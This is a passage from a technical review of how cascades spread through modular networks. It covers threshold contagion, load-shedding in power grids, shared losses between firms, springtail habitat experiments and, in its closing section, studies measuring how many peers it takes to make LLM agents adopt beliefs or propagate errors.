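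Random scattering avoids this because small modules receive unequal shares of the seeds by chance. If 19 per cent of nodes are seeds, a module of 160 nodes has about 30 on average, but roughly one module in five has 35 or more. At θ = 0.4 and 20 neighbours per node, 35 seeds are just enough to fill an isolated module. These modules can fill first and help tip others through their bridges. In a module of 50,000 nodes, the share of seeds would typically differ from the average by only about 0.2 percentage points, so the effect would almost vanish. With scattered seeds, the optimum therefore depends on modules being small or differing in some other way.

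Nematzadeh and colleagues kept the average share of seeds at 19 per cent and varied how unevenly the seeds were spread across modules. Cascades were largest when the differences between modules were moderate. When the differences were small, no module had enough seeds to start a cascade. When they were very large, a few modules activated but could not tip the many that had hardly any seeds. The researchers compare each module to a single large node whose threshold depends on how many seeds it contains. A cascade among such nodes needs some that tip easily and others that are only slightly harder to tip, so that each activation can lead to the next.

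### Seeds with many neighbours

Seeding the best-connected nodes changes how many seeds a cascade needs but hardly changes how many bridges it needs. Snyder and colleagues compared random seeds with highest-degree seeds in two-module networks of 25,000 nodes, again with θ = 0.4 and an average of 20 neighbours per node. They varied the degree distribution from one in which most nodes have close to 20 neighbours to one in which a few have hundreds.

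In the first kind of network, the best-connected 10 per cent of nodes hold about 14 per cent of all link ends, so choosing them as seeds makes little difference. In the second, by a rough calculation, they hold about 60 per cent. Seeding them makes many more neighbours active at the start, so a global cascade needs far fewer seeds. But random seeds become less effective as degrees become more unequal, because most of them have few neighbours.

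The minimum share of bridges stayed between 0.20 and 0.26, depending on the degree distribution. It was the same for both kinds of seed, as the proof by Snyder and colleagues requires. When the two modules had different degree distributions, the receiving module's distribution affected the minimum most. The minimum was about 0.19 when the receiving module had fairly even degrees and about 0.23 when it had very unequal ones.

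In the simulations, cascades crossed between modules with slightly fewer bridges than the equations predicted. Snyder and colleagues suspect this is because short loops, which the equations ignore, expose some nodes repeatedly. If so, cascades could enter modules in observed networks more easily than the theory predicts, because those networks usually have many more short loops.

### A dense module and a sparse one

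Curato and Lillo kept the two modules equal in size but let one have more internal links than the other. They held the average degree at 20 and θ at 0.4, and at first seeded 34 per cent of one module, as in the original study. In this setup, global cascades also occurred in two kinds of network that are not modular in the usual sense.

In a core-periphery network, a dense core is joined to a periphery whose members link mainly to the core. Suppose core nodes average 26 links to each other and six to the periphery, while peripheral nodes average six links to the core and two to each other. If 34 per cent of the core are seeds, about 28 per cent of a core node's neighbours are active at the start, and the tree-like equations predict that the whole core becomes active. On average, three quarters of a peripheral node's neighbours are then active, so the periphery becomes active too.

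Curato and Lillo found that cascades seeded in the periphery never entered the core at θ = 0.4, though they could at θ = 0.2. Even a fully active periphery supplies only 19 per cent of a core node's neighbours, which is too few to activate the node at the higher threshold.

The other kind is a nearly bipartite network, where almost every link is a bridge. Nodes in B have nearly all their neighbours in A, so about 34 per cent of their neighbours are active on average, compared with 17 per cent when μ is 1/2. About a fifth of B activates at the first step. These nodes activate more of A, which activates more of B, and the cascade grows by alternating between the two, a pattern Nematzadeh and colleagues had noticed in 2014. As μ rises from 0 to 1, global cascades therefore appear, disappear and appear again.

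In all these networks, some nodes have a high concentration of seeds among their neighbours. These nodes are in the seeded module in modular and core-periphery networks, and in the other module in bipartite networks. A random network spreads the seeds thinly across all nodes' neighbourhoods, which is why it is the least favourable to cascades with this number of seeds.

Curato and Lillo then looked for the network that needs the fewest seeds. The best ones had a very dense seeded module with a few bridges to a sparse one:

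| | Equal modules, at their optimum | Dense module and sparse module |
|---|---|---|
| Inside links per node, seeded module | 15.7 | 28 to 34 |
| Inside links per node, other module | 15.7 | 2 to 8 |
| Bridges per node | 4.3 | 2 |
| Share of all links that are bridges | 22% | 10% |
| Seeds needed, as a share of all nodes | about 15% | 13% |

Two bridges are only a small share of a dense node's neighbours, so they hardly weaken the spread in the dense module, where it starts. But they make up at least a fifth of a sparse node's neighbours, so each one has more influence on the sparse node it reaches. Sparse modules are also easier to tip because chance gives some of their nodes an unusually high share of active neighbours. In the tree-like equations, the critical share is about 18 per cent with ten neighbours per node and 22 per cent with 20.

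The saving in seeds is small because the same effect works against the dense module. With 30 neighbours per node, an isolated module needs about 24 per cent of its nodes to be seeds.

Modularity (Q) alone is not enough to predict whether a cascade will spread on these networks, or whether it will spread from the dense module but not from the sparse one. The best networks all have the same share of bridges and need about the same number of seeds, but their Q ranges from about 0.08 to 0.28 because Q also depends on how unequally the links are divided between the modules. The upper value happens to match the optimum for equal modules.

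### Speed instead of size

A cascade that would eventually reach everyone may spread slowly enough for someone to stop it. Peng and colleagues measured the speed of cascades in two-module networks with ten neighbours per node and θ = 0.35. The seeds were 10 per cent of all nodes, all in module A. Cascades were global for μ between about 0.13 and 0.24, and fastest at 0.17.

At μ = 0.13, module B barely starts before module A has finished. At 0.21, the two modules finish almost together, but both take longer. At 0.17, B still lags behind A, but the cascade spreads through each module at close to that module's highest speed. The whole cascade is therefore not fastest when the modules finish at the same time.

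When 20 per cent of all nodes are seeds, the optimum disappears. Every extra bridge speeds up the cascade, so it is fastest in a network with no modules (μ = 1/2). The critical share of seeds for these settings is about 13 per cent, which matches the lower limit of 0.13 on μ. Because 20 per cent is above that share, A fills whatever the value of μ, and bridges no longer do serious harm.

The best modularity also depends on how far the cascade has to spread. A cascade that starts at 10 per cent reaches 15 per cent of the network fastest when there are no bridges, because module A alone has enough nodes. It reaches 99 per cent fastest at μ = 0.17. Peng and colleagues found a similar shift when they fixed the time instead. The cascade was largest at μ = 0 after 500 steps, in which each node updates about five times, and at μ = 0.17 after 1,500 steps. A network in which a cascade spreads fastest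 at first may therefore keep it from spreading further later.

### Benchmark graphs and observed networks

Peng and colleagues repeated the speed tests on benchmark graphs of 25,000 nodes and on a Twitter network of 81,306 users, in which an algorithm had found 70 communities. They used θ = 0.3 and scattered the seeds over the whole network. They varied the Twitter network's modularity by repeatedly picking two links and swapping their ends, which left each user's number of neighbours unchanged.

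Cascades again spread fastest at an intermediate modularity, but the best value depended on the network and the number of seeds. Seeding 10 per cent of nodes caused global cascades over a wide range of modularity on the benchmark graphs, but never activated more than about 65 per cent of users on the Twitter network. With many seeds, the best value fluctuated and small changes in modularity made little difference. The pattern was similar on six other networks of 50,515 to 317,080 nodes, including email, social and collaboration networks.

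These tests were not fully realistic. The procedure moved each link about once on average, which probably destroyed most of the original triangles. The resulting networks kept the observed networks' degrees and communities, but not the local structure that matters most to complex contagion. Peng and colleagues also simulated the cascades, and they leave it to future work to test the relationship between modularity and speed on real ones.

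### Adoption that can reverse

People abandon habits, and failed machines come back into service. Su, Wang and colleagues (2018) allow for this in *Optimal community structure for social contagions* by letting adopters return to their earlier state. At each step, an adopter passes a unit of information to each neighbour with probability λ and gives up the behaviour with probability 0.1. A non-adopter adopts once it has received five units. The network has a million nodes in two equal modules, with 20 neighbours per node, and all the seeds are in one module.

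Bridges can weaken the spread in the first module because they replace links inside it, even though the threshold is a number of units rather than a fraction of neighbours.

The trade-off behind optimal modularity remains when adoption is reversible. With a seed fraction of 0.07, Su and colleagues found an intermediate range of μ in which the behaviour spread to both modules at λ = 0.7 and λ = 0.9. With fewer bridges it stayed in the first module, and with more it died out. At λ = 0.5 there was no such range. With a seed fraction of 0.4, extra bridges never stopped the first module from filling, so the upper limit disappeared.

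But a module can no longer fill completely, because adopters keep dropping out. Even if every non-adopter received enough information to adopt at the next step, about 9 per cent of the module would be inactive at any time. The behaviour survives only if adopters keep winning back those who leave. As a result, for a range of values of λ, the same network ends with widespread adoption if it starts with many adopters and with almost none if it starts with few. Cutting λ or removing bridges after a behaviour has spread may therefore fail to reverse it, even if the same change would have prevented the spread.

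Su and colleagues also mapped how the outcome depends on μ and λ. The regions with no spread, spread in one module, and spread in both modules meet at a single point. Near that point, a small change in the share of bridges can move the system from one outcome to another.

They report that placing seeds in both modules does not change their conclusions, but they do not show the results. If this claim covers equal numbers of seeds in each module, it is hard to reconcile with the 2018 chapter, because μ would again not affect the average outcome in two large modules that are otherwise identical. The claim is more plausible for unequal seeding, or for the dependence on past adoption, which does not require modules.

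### Group interactions and noisy adoption

Most of this work assumes that people influence each other in pairs and that nobody adopts below the threshold. Studies from 2025 and 2026 relax both assumptions, but little work tests whether an optimal modularity still exists without them.

Kim, Lee and Goh (2026) give the closest result on groups in *Optimality in group-driven social dynamics on hypergraphs*. A hypergraph is a network whose links can join more than two nodes. In their model, each person has six ordinary links and belongs to three groups of three. A person can catch the behaviour from one active neighbour through an ordinary link, or from a group once both other members are active. Active people eventually recover and cannot become active again.

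Kim and colleagues varied how many of the ordinary links joined people who already shared a group. Cascades were largest, and started most easily, when such links covered about half of the pairs within groups. A link inside a group helps one active member activate a second, and the two can then act together on the third. A link outside the group carries the behaviour to other groups. Earlier approximations had suggested that more links inside groups always helped cascades. The optimum persisted when people differed somewhat in how many groups and links they had, but not when they differed too much.

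This is the same trade-off between reinforcement and reach, but at the scale of three-person groups. The groups overlap and do not form larger modules, so the result is closer to the earlier findings on triangles than to a test of modularity.

Laber, Dies and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of higher-order interactions and homophily on information access inequality*, divide the population in two and vary how often people interact within their own half. Their model includes groups of up to four people and can make several informed members more persuasive than the sum of their separate effects. But they measured which half received information first, not how far it spread. Nobody in the model forgets, and even one informed member can pass the information on, so everyone in a connected network eventually receives it. The model could therefore have an optimum for speed but not for final size.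 They also found that a modest number of mixed groups of one size reduced the inequality caused by segregated groups of another size, which suggests that a single figure for the share of bridges may not be enough when people interact in groups.

Noisy adoption has been studied even less. The model in which Aiyappa and colleagues found an optimum allows random noise in belief updates, but they did not set out to measure how much noise the optimum could withstand. In *Emergence of Phase Transitions in Complex Contagions*, Sharma and Singh (2026) give every adoption a probability that depends on personal preference, neighbours and overall popularity. They use networks with a well-connected core and a periphery, but do not vary modularity.

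We can still work out what one kind of noise would do to the original model. Suppose that a share r of module B adopts spontaneously and stays active. These nodes act as extra seeds, so once A is full, B fills if

μ + (1 − μ)r > 0.217.

With no spontaneous adopters, the minimum μ needed to fill B is 0.217. It falls to about 0.18 when 5 per cent of B's nodes have adopted spontaneously, and to 0.13 when 10 per cent have. Above 21.7 per cent, B fills without any bridges. If each node has a 0.1 per cent chance of adopting spontaneously at each step, B reaches that level in about 245 steps. After that, modularity affects only how soon B fills. Spontaneous adoption would therefore shift the optimum towards stronger modules at first and eventually remove it. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction in simulations that vary both modularity and the rate of spontaneous adoption.

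### When to expect an intermediate optimum

Unless the table says otherwise, the total number of links is fixed and adoption is permanent.

| Condition | Effect on the optimum | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More equal modules, seeds in one | Survives only if thresholds are lower | Nematzadeh and colleagues; Peng and colleagues |
| Seeds scattered over many small modules | Appears, because some modules get more seeds by chance | Nematzadeh and colleagues |
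| The same number of seeds in every module | Vanishes; μ does not affect final size | Nematzadeh and colleagues |
| Highest-degree nodes as seeds | Stays at about the same μ but needs fewer seeds | Snyder and colleagues |
| Dense seeded module, sparse receiving module | Moves to fewer bridges and slightly fewer seeds | Curato and Lillo |
| Seeds in the periphery, θ = 0.4 | Vanishes; the core stays inactive | Curato and Lillo |
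| Almost all links are bridges | A second range of global cascades appears | Curato and Lillo |
| Speed, seeds in 10% of nodes | Appears inside the range that allows global cascades | Peng and colleagues |
| Speed, seeds in 20% of nodes | Vanishes; no modules is fastest | Peng and colleagues |
| Small target or little time | Moves towards μ = 0 | Peng and colleagues |
| Reversible adoption, few seeds | Appears if λ is high enough | Su and colleagues |
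| Reversible adoption, many seeds | Vanishes; extra bridges do not stop the spread | Su and colleagues |
| Spontaneous adoption | Moves to fewer bridges, then vanishes for final size | Calculation above; no direct test |
| Simple contagion | Vanishes; modules only slow the spread | Nematzadeh and colleagues |

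## Does the same rule hold when failures spread by overload or shared losses?

The same rule does not hold, because links can then limit damage as well as spread it. In the threshold models, a failed node counts as one failure to each of its neighbours, however many it has. Overloads and financial losses are divided among neighbours, so the more one neighbour takes, the less is left for the others. An intermediate level of connection can therefore make large cascades rarest, whereas under a threshold rule it can make them largest.

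### How load moves between two networks

Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, studied overloads with the sandpile model, in which grains of sand represent load. Grains fall one at a time on random nodes. A node with k neighbours can hold up to k − 1 grains. One more makes it topple, passing one grain to each neighbour and leaving it empty. Any neighbour that was already full then topples too, and the next grain falls only when the cascade has stopped. Each grain has a small chance of vanishing whenever it moves (1 per cent in the main simulations), which keeps the network from filling up permanently.

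In the main simulations, two networks, A and B, had 2,000 nodes each, and every node had three neighbours in its own network. With probability p, a node also had one link to a random node in the other network. Brummitt and colleagues dropped two million grains and recorded how often a cascade caused more than 1,000 topplings in A.

As p rose from 0.001 to about 0.075, the chance of such a cascade fell by 70 per cent. For cascades that started in A, it fell by 80 per cent. Above p ≈ 0.075, large cascades became more common again. At p ≈ 0.075, about 150 bridges join the two networks, or 2.4 per cent of all links, which gives a modularity Q of about 0.48. A is therefore safest when the two networks are almost completely separate, though having some bridges is much safer than having none.

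A few bridges help because a sandpile is always on the verge of a large cascade. After many grains have fallen, a node with k neighbours is equally likely to hold any number of grains from 0 to k − 1, so an arriving grain topples it with probability 1/k. In an isolated network with three neighbours per node, a toppled node sends out three grains, each with a one in three chance of toppling its target. On average, each toppling causes exactly one more, which is the borderline between cascades dying out and continuing to grow.

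With bridges, a toppling in A leads on average to 1 − p/4 further topplings in A and p/4 in B, or 0.981 and 0.019 at p = 0.075. The total is still one, but the loss to B compounds. After 50 rounds, the average number of topplings that descend from the first one without leaving A is 0.39, compared with 1 without bridges. Bridges therefore hardly affect short cascades but make long ones much rarer. B usually absorbs the diverted load, because most cascades are small.

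Too many bridges are harmful for two reasons. They let more cascades spread from B to A and let diverted load return. They also increase the total load, because each new bridge raises the capacity of the two nodes it joins. A node with k neighbours holds (k − 1)/2 grains on average, so each bridge adds half a grain at each end. Without bridges, the two networks hold about 4,000 grains, and 150 bridges add about 150 more.

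### Safer for whom, and from what?

The best number of bridges depends on which cascades matter most. Cascades of up to about 50 topplings in A were least common with no bridges and became steadily more common as p rose. Those of 100 to 150 topplings were most common at p ≈ 0.05. Only the large cascades were least common at 0.075. An operator who cuts bridges because small failures keep crossing them may therefore make large cascades more likely.

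What is best for A may also be worse for the two networks together. The largest cascades across the whole system grew as p increased, roughly in line with the added capacity. To test whether capacity explained the growth, Brummitt and colleagues had each bridge replace a link inside a network, which kept capacity the same, and the largest cascades then did not grow significantly. As with the threshold rule, the effect depends on whether bridges are added or replace existing links, but here added bridges are more dangerous.

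The number of bridges that makes large cascades rarest also differs between networks with different capacities. When nodes had three neighbours inside A and four inside B, large cascades in A were rarest at p ≈ 0.05 and those in B at p ≈ 0.3. Cascades that start in the higher-capacity network do about 25 per cent more damage in the other network than cascades going the opposite way. Brummitt and colleagues suggest that this could lead to an arms race, with capacity added to each network to protect it from the other.

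Brummitt and colleagues also ran the model on the layouts of two real power grids in the south-eastern United States. The grids have 439 and 504 buses, the junctions where power lines meet, and only eight lines connect the two grids. The researchers compared this layout with one that had no connecting lines and one that had 16. More connections made the largest cascades within a grid smaller, as we would expect when the number of connections is so far below the optimum.

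This benefit depends on how stable the other grid is. With 16 connections, once each node in the first grid was about 15 times as likely to receive new load as each node in the second, the largest cascades spreading from the first grid into the second were as large as those starting in the second. The actual ratio for these two grids was about 0.7, though some connected grids in the region had ratios above 15.

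The simulations show what could happen on such layouts but do not predict real blackouts. Sand does not obey the physical laws that govern electricity, although blackouts resemble sand avalanches in that many are small and a few are enormous. The main simulations also cover only fairly modular networks, since even at p = 1, where every node has a bridge, three quarters of all links are still inside A or B.

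The result also requires links that can absorb load. In other models of connected infrastructure, a node fails when a node it depends on in another network fails, as a water pump stops when its power station does. Brummitt and colleagues note that in those models the risk of a system-wide failure only rises as dependence increases. The result is therefore a reason to add power lines that bring in spare electricity, but not to make more pumps depend on power stations.

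### Sharing losses between firms

Firms can insure each other by holding stakes in each other's projects, but these stakes also expose them to each other's losses. In *Risk-sharing and contagion in networks*, Cabrales, Gottardi and Vega-Redondo (2017) worked out which way of dividing firms into groups leads to the fewest defaults on average.

Each firm in their model has one project and a fixed debt. It keeps about half of its project and exchanges the rest for stakes in the projects of the K other firms in its group. Firms in different groups have no links. Losses are so rare that they hit at most one project at a time. A firm defaults if its holdings are worth less than its debt.

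Suppose each of 12 firms owes 490 and has a project that normally returns 500. A firm can lose up to 10 and survive. The most common shock reduces a project's return by 16, which would bankrupt a firm that owned the whole project. A firm that has exchanged half of its project with others in its group loses only 8 and survives, as do the others. This protection works even in groups of two.

When losses are larger, the size of the groups affects how many firms default. If a project loses 100, its own firm bears 50 and defaults however the firms are grouped. In a pair, the partner bears the other 50 and defaults too. In a single group of 12, each of the 11 other firms bears about 4.5 and survives. But if the project loses 300, each of those 11 firms bears about 13.6 and all 12 default, compared with only two if the firms are paired.

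The best group size therefore depends on how often a large shock is big enough to bring down a whole group. Suppose the chance that a large shock costs more than x is (16/x)^γ, for any x above 16. This is a Pareto distribution, and a lower γ means that very large losses are more common. (Losses above 500 count as 500, which does not affect the results.) If all firms in a group hold equal stakes, each of the other K firms bears a share 1/(2K) of the loss. It defaults if this comes to more than 10, which has a probability of (0.8/K)^γ. The expected number of other firms that default is therefore

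K(0.8/K)^γ = 0.8^γ K^(1 − γ).

If γ is above one, this number falls as the group grows, so all firms should share one group. If γ is below one, the number rises, so firms should form pairs. The table gives the values for our 12 firms. In the last column, 80 per cent of large shocks come from the distribution with γ = 2 and 20 per cent from the one with γ = 0.5.

| Division of the 12 firms | Other firms defaulting, γ = 2 | Other firms defaulting, γ = 0.5 | Other firms defaulting, mixture |
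|---|---|---|---|
| Six pairs | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Four groups of three | 0.32 | 1.26 | 0.51 |
| Three groups of four | 0.21 | 1.55 | 0.48 |
| Two groups of six | 0.13 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| One group of 12 | 0.06 | 2.97 | 0.64 |

A loss must exceed 220 to bring down the group of 12. At γ = 2, only about 0.5 per cent of large shocks exceed that, compared with 27 per cent at γ = 0.5. Groups of four do best under the mixture because they are large enough to absorb most losses but small enough to limit the damage from the worst ones. Cabrales and colleagues proved that such mixtures can make an intermediate size best for each firm.

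In these averages, ten defaults at once count the same as ten separate ones. In the γ = 2 column, when firms are in pairs, the partner defaults in 64 per cent of large shocks. The single group almost always survives, but occasionally all 11 other firms default together. A regulator mainly worried about the whole system collapsing might still prefer smaller groups.

Firms that choose their own partners may not form the best groups. Suppose there were only six firms, facing the same mixture of shocks. Four of them would do best to form a group and leave the other two as a pair. A large shock would then cause an average of 0.55 defaults among other firms, compared with 0.50 if all six shared their losses equally. The average is higher because the two excluded firms lose more than the four gain.

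Firms that face different kinds of risk should also form separate groups, because the best group size depends on the kind of risk. Cabrales and colleagues suggest this could be a reason to separate commercial banks from investment banks, if investment banks are more exposed to very large losses.

Complete separation is not always the best way to limit contagion. If most losses are moderate but one particular very large loss is also fairly likely, each firm may do best to hold unequal stakes in all the others. A firm can then survive the very large loss if the loss hits a project in which the firm has a small stake.

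Firms in this model default together because they hold stakes in the same failed project. One default does not cause another, so losses do not spread in a chain as they do in the sandpile. Cabrales and colleagues cite their other work, which argues that chains of default would not change the main features of the best structure. The model also concerns the size of separate groups, not the number of bridges between them, so its intermediate optimum is not a value of μ and cannot be compared with the one for threshold cascades.

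### An experiment with springtails

Ecologists have used living animals to test whether modules contain damage. *Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact* (Gilarranz, 2017) reported an experiment on springtails (*Folsomia candida*), tiny arthropods that live in soil. Hundreds of them lived in a network of connected patches and could move freely between them. The researchers removed animals from one patch and measured how the effect spread within that patch's module and to other modules.

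In highly modular networks, the disturbance stayed within the module where it began. Gilarranz, Rayfield and colleagues (2014) used image recognition to follow the populations before and after the disturbance, as they describe in *Networks on the workbench*, an earlier report on the experiment. Among patches the same number of links from the depleted one, those in its module had fewer animals than those in other modules, so distance alone cannot account for the containment.

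A link between habitat patches both spreads a shortage and helps to repair it. Suppose two patches each send the other ten animals a week. If one patch loses all its animals, the other still sends ten but receives none, so its population falls while the empty patch starts to recover. Dividing the network into modules keeps the shortage away from most patches, but leaves fewer patches to restock the empty one.

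Modules can also be a disadvantage when nothing goes wrong. *The importance of being modular* (Sales-Pardo, 2017), a commentary on the experiment, notes that more modular systems had smaller populations when undisturbed but larger ones when disturbed. The evidence for the disadvantage comes from a mathematical model of the system. In the experiment itself, the 2014 report found no trend in total population among networks of the same size with different modularity.

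Other ecological work supports the idea that modules can contain a disturbance that starts in one place. *Understanding resilience and stability in complex ecological networks*, a thesis on seaweeds, found in experiments and simulations that modularity slowed the spread of algal turf from one module to others. Turf also spread less easily through modular networks than through random ones. Because turf grows into new patches, it is more like a contagion than a shortage of springtails is.

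Links may matter more when a disturbance affects several places at once. *Corridor quality buffers extinction under extreme droughts* describes an experiment on the same species of springtail that varied drought severity, the number of patches affected and the quality of the corridors between patches. Better corridors helped protect the populations from extinction. Isolation does not protect a module from a drought that starts inside it, but animals from wetter patches can recolonise the module if they can reach it.

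*Exotic Plant Infestation Is Associated with Decreased Modularity*, a field study of plants and their pollinators, similarly suggests that chance events can wipe out a module with few links to others because no species from outside can rescue it, so some intermediate modularity may be best. The study covered a single year and had no separate measure of stability, so it could not test this idea. The springtail experiment could not settle it either, because it disturbed only one patch, the situation in which isolation should help most.

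### Comparing the mechanisms

The same bridge can be a danger or a safeguard, depending on what it carries.

| Mechanism | What a link transmits | What a link absorbs | Modularity that limits damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple contagion | A chance of infection | Nothing | High, though modules may only delay the spread |
| Threshold rule (a fraction of neighbours), seeds in one module | The influence of an active neighbour | No damage, but an inactive neighbour lowers the active fraction | Low if there are too few seeds to fill a network without modules; otherwise high |
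| Load-shedding | Excess load | Load, if the other network has spare capacity | High but not complete for large cascades in one network; complete separation for small ones |
| Shared losses | Part of a loss | The rest of the owner's loss, up to what the other firms can bear | No division if very large losses are rare, pairs if they are common, medium-sized groups for some mixtures |
| Movement of animals | A shortage of arrivals | Part of the shortage, as new arrivals refill the patch | High for a disturbance in one place; low if there is none |

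A link between groups absorbs failures only while the group at the other end has spare capacity. In the sandpile, B protects A because B can usually take more load. In the financial model, large groups fail when a loss exceeds what all their members can bear. The links become less useful if a heatwave strains both power grids at once, or if every bank loses money on the same kind of loan. The two models leave out this kind of shock, because Brummitt and colleagues add load one grain at a time, and Cabrales and colleagues allow only one project to fail.

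In many systems, failures can also spread in more than one way. A power line between two grids can carry spare electricity, while a data link between their control rooms can carry malicious software. Cutting the data link may protect both grids, but cutting the power line may leave each more exposed to its own overloads. A designer therefore needs to know what each bridge carries before deciding how many to allow between groups of banks, power stations or AI agents.

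## How do beliefs and errors spread in networks of AI agents?

AI agents influence each other mostly through messages, so whether modules would contain a false belief depends on how many messages it takes to convince an agent. If one is enough, the belief spreads like a disease and modules mainly delay it. If it takes several, modules can block the belief, and it might spread furthest when an intermediate share of links connect different modules. Researchers can measure how many it takes more easily in AI agents than in people, because they can ask a language model the same question thousands of times and change only the number of peers who agree.

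### How many peers does it take to convince an agent?

In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas told an LLM how many of its ten peers had accepted a forecast, such as the next day's temperature in Boston, and asked it to adopt or decline the forecast. As more peers agreed, the probability of adoption followed an S-shaped curve, changing little at first and then rising steeply.

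The threshold here is the number of endorsing peers at which adoption becomes more likely than not. It was higher for less plausible forecasts:

| Model and forecast | Plausible | Borderline | Implausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, temperature (22, 35 or 45°C) | 2.1 | 5.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, commuting time (35 minutes, 3 hours or 6 hours) | 3.3 | 3.6 | 7.1 |

It also mattered who endorsed a forecast. Qwen accepted a plausible temperature once three expert peers endorsed it, but needed more than nine endorsements from peers with a reputation for spreading rumours. The agent's persona, a short description of its character in the prompt, had an even stronger effect. Credulous agents adopted implausible forecasts after a single endorsement, and highly sceptical ones never adopted anything. A few lines of instructions can therefore determine whether a belief spreads among agents running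 the same model as a simple contagion, as a complex one or not at all.

The standard persona may also have helped produce the S-shape, because it included something close to a threshold rule. The agent was told that it tends to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do, unless the claim is clearly false.

### A fraction of contacts or a number?

In the two-module model, a node activates when a fixed fraction of its neighbours are active. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested whether agents behave this way. They told Mistral 7B how many of the accounts it followed supported a political post and asked whether it would reshare the post, repeating the question 200 times for each combination of numbers.

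The agent almost never shared a post that two of its ten contacts had shared. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it 20 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the content. The table shows how many contacts had to share a post before the agent was more likely than not to share it too.

| Contacts | Fraction that must share | Number that must share |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.28–0.34 | 6–7 |
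| 50 | 0.18–0.29 | 9–15 |
| 152 | 0.08–0.12 | 12–18 |

An agent with more than seven times as many contacts needed only two to three times as many of them to share before it did, so the threshold was neither a fixed number nor a fixed fraction of contacts. Bridges to inactive agents would therefore still dilute the influence of an agent's own module, but less than if the threshold were a fixed fraction.

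Agents also needed more reinforcement to share some posts than others. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the post supporting gun ownership, the agent shared it 82 per cent of the time, compared with at most 23 per cent for each of the other three posts. In a network without triangles where every agent has three contacts, cascades begin when this probability reaches 50 per cent, so only the gun post could spread from a single seed in such a network.

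Baumann and Starnini then put the measured probabilities into the cascade equations for tree-like networks. The predictions closely matched simulations in which 1,000 agents each queried the model, including the share of seeds at which cascades became global. The predictions failed when the researchers ignored how an agent's response depends on its number of contacts. The same method could in principle predict cascades between modules, but the networks they studied had no built-in modules and few triangles.

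How often a system prompts its agents can matter as much as the shape of the curve. In these simulations an agent decided again only when another contact shared the post, whereas Banerjee and Moghaddas had undecided agents decide at every step. If an agent has a 5 per cent chance of adopting at each step, it has a 54 per cent chance of adopting within 15 steps, even if no more of its peers adopt. The rare adoptions that Eckles and colleagues studied can therefore become common when agents are prompted often.

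### Do clustered networks of agents produce larger cascades?

Banerjee and Moghaddas placed 30 agents either on a clustered ring, with each agent linked to the three nearest on either side, or on a random network with the same average degree. They seeded 12 per cent of the agents and ran each arrangement 100 times. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen run on the ring reached more agents than a randomly chosen run on the random network, counting ties as half.

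| Model and forecast | Mean share reached, clustered | Mean share reached, random | Chance that the clustered run was larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, temperature | 0.67 | 0.43 | about 68% |
| Mistral, temperature | 0.83 | 0.65 | about 60% |
| Qwen, commuting time | 0.62 | 0.48 | about 60% |

Clustering had an advantage with both models and both kinds of forecast, but the conditions favoured it. The researchers chose forecasts that were neither certain to spread nor certain to fail, since the network can make little difference when the outcome is certain. The ring had only 30 agents, none more than five links from any other, so it avoided the long paths that slow cascades on large lattices. The result therefore supports the trade-off between reach and reinforcement in a network of this size, but does not show which would matter more among thousands of agents.

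The simulation also converted the share of an agent's neighbours that believed the forecast into a number out of ten before showing it to the agent. Baumann and Starnini measured an effect of the number of contacts, which this conversion removes.

### A consensus that outlasts its cause

Banerjee and Moghaddas also measured how readily agents abandon a belief. They gradually raised the share of permanent believers in a population to as much as 40 per cent, then lowered it again. Once everyone had adopted the forecast, everyone kept it, even when no permanent believers were left.

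With both models, the less plausible the forecast, the larger the gap between the pressure needed to establish it and the pressure needed to keep it. The one exception was a plausible temperature with Mistral, which spread so easily that there was no gap to measure.

Su and colleagues found a similar dependence on the starting point in their model of reversible adoption. In this experiment, the starting point matters because under full consensus every agent learns that all ten of its peers still believe the forecast, and its prompt adds that it currently believes the forecast too. The experiment withdrew support for the belief but did not introduce contrary evidence or agents who argued against it, so it does not show how well a consensus would survive active correction.

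### Errors that pass through a single contact

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, assume that one message can be enough. In their model, an agent that receives a false claim either rejects it or adopts it and passes it on until a correction arrives. The error starts to multiply if each agent that repeats it leads, on average, more than one other agent to do the same. If every agent has k links, this average is

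R = qτk,

where q is the probability that an exposed agent adopts the claim, and τ is the average number of exposures that a link carries before the sender stops. With q = 1/3 and τ = 0.12, R is 0.64 at 16 links per agent and 1.2 at 30. Adding links can therefore turn an error that dies out into one that spreads.

This changes if each sender has a fixed amount of communication, b, to divide among its contacts. Each link then carries b/k exposures, and k cancels:

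R = qb.

An agent that sends 20 messages causes 20 exposures, whether it sends ten to each of two contacts or one to each of 20. With b = 1.8 and q = 1/3, R is therefore 0.6 however many links the agents have. The number of links can still affect how far an error spreads. In simulations with 32 agents and R fixed at 1.2, the chance that an error reached at least seven of them varied between 16 and 28 per cent.

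Neither formula includes the share of links that run between modules, so replacing links within modules with links between them leaves R unchanged if every agent keeps the same number of links, as expected for a simple contagion.

Niu and colleagues find that an intermediate number of links can be best, but for another reason. They require agents to reach a target accuracy by majority vote as well as to stop errors from multiplying. The lower limit comes from the vote, which needs enough independent opinions to be accurate. If each agent is right 65 per cent of the time and the target is 90 per cent, an agent needs at least 16 neighbours. At q = 1/3 and τ = 0.12, errors multiply when agents have more than 25 neighbours.

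They also ran a small experiment with six agents based on the model Grok 4.3. One agent began with a false answer to a fictional question. Each of the other five had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90. Any false report they saw from a peer was labelled with a reliability of 0.80.

| Links per agent | Neighbours of the seed that adopted the error | Share of exposed neighbours that adopted | Share of the other five agents finally reached |
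|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1/3 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1/3 | 0.33 |

More links exposed more agents to the error but did not make any one agent easier to persuade. The model always followed the source with the higher stated reliability, so only the two agents whose sources were rated below 0.80 could adopt the error. Both had adopted it at four links, so adding more links did not increase its final reach. The results showed no evidence that an intermediate number of links was best or worst.

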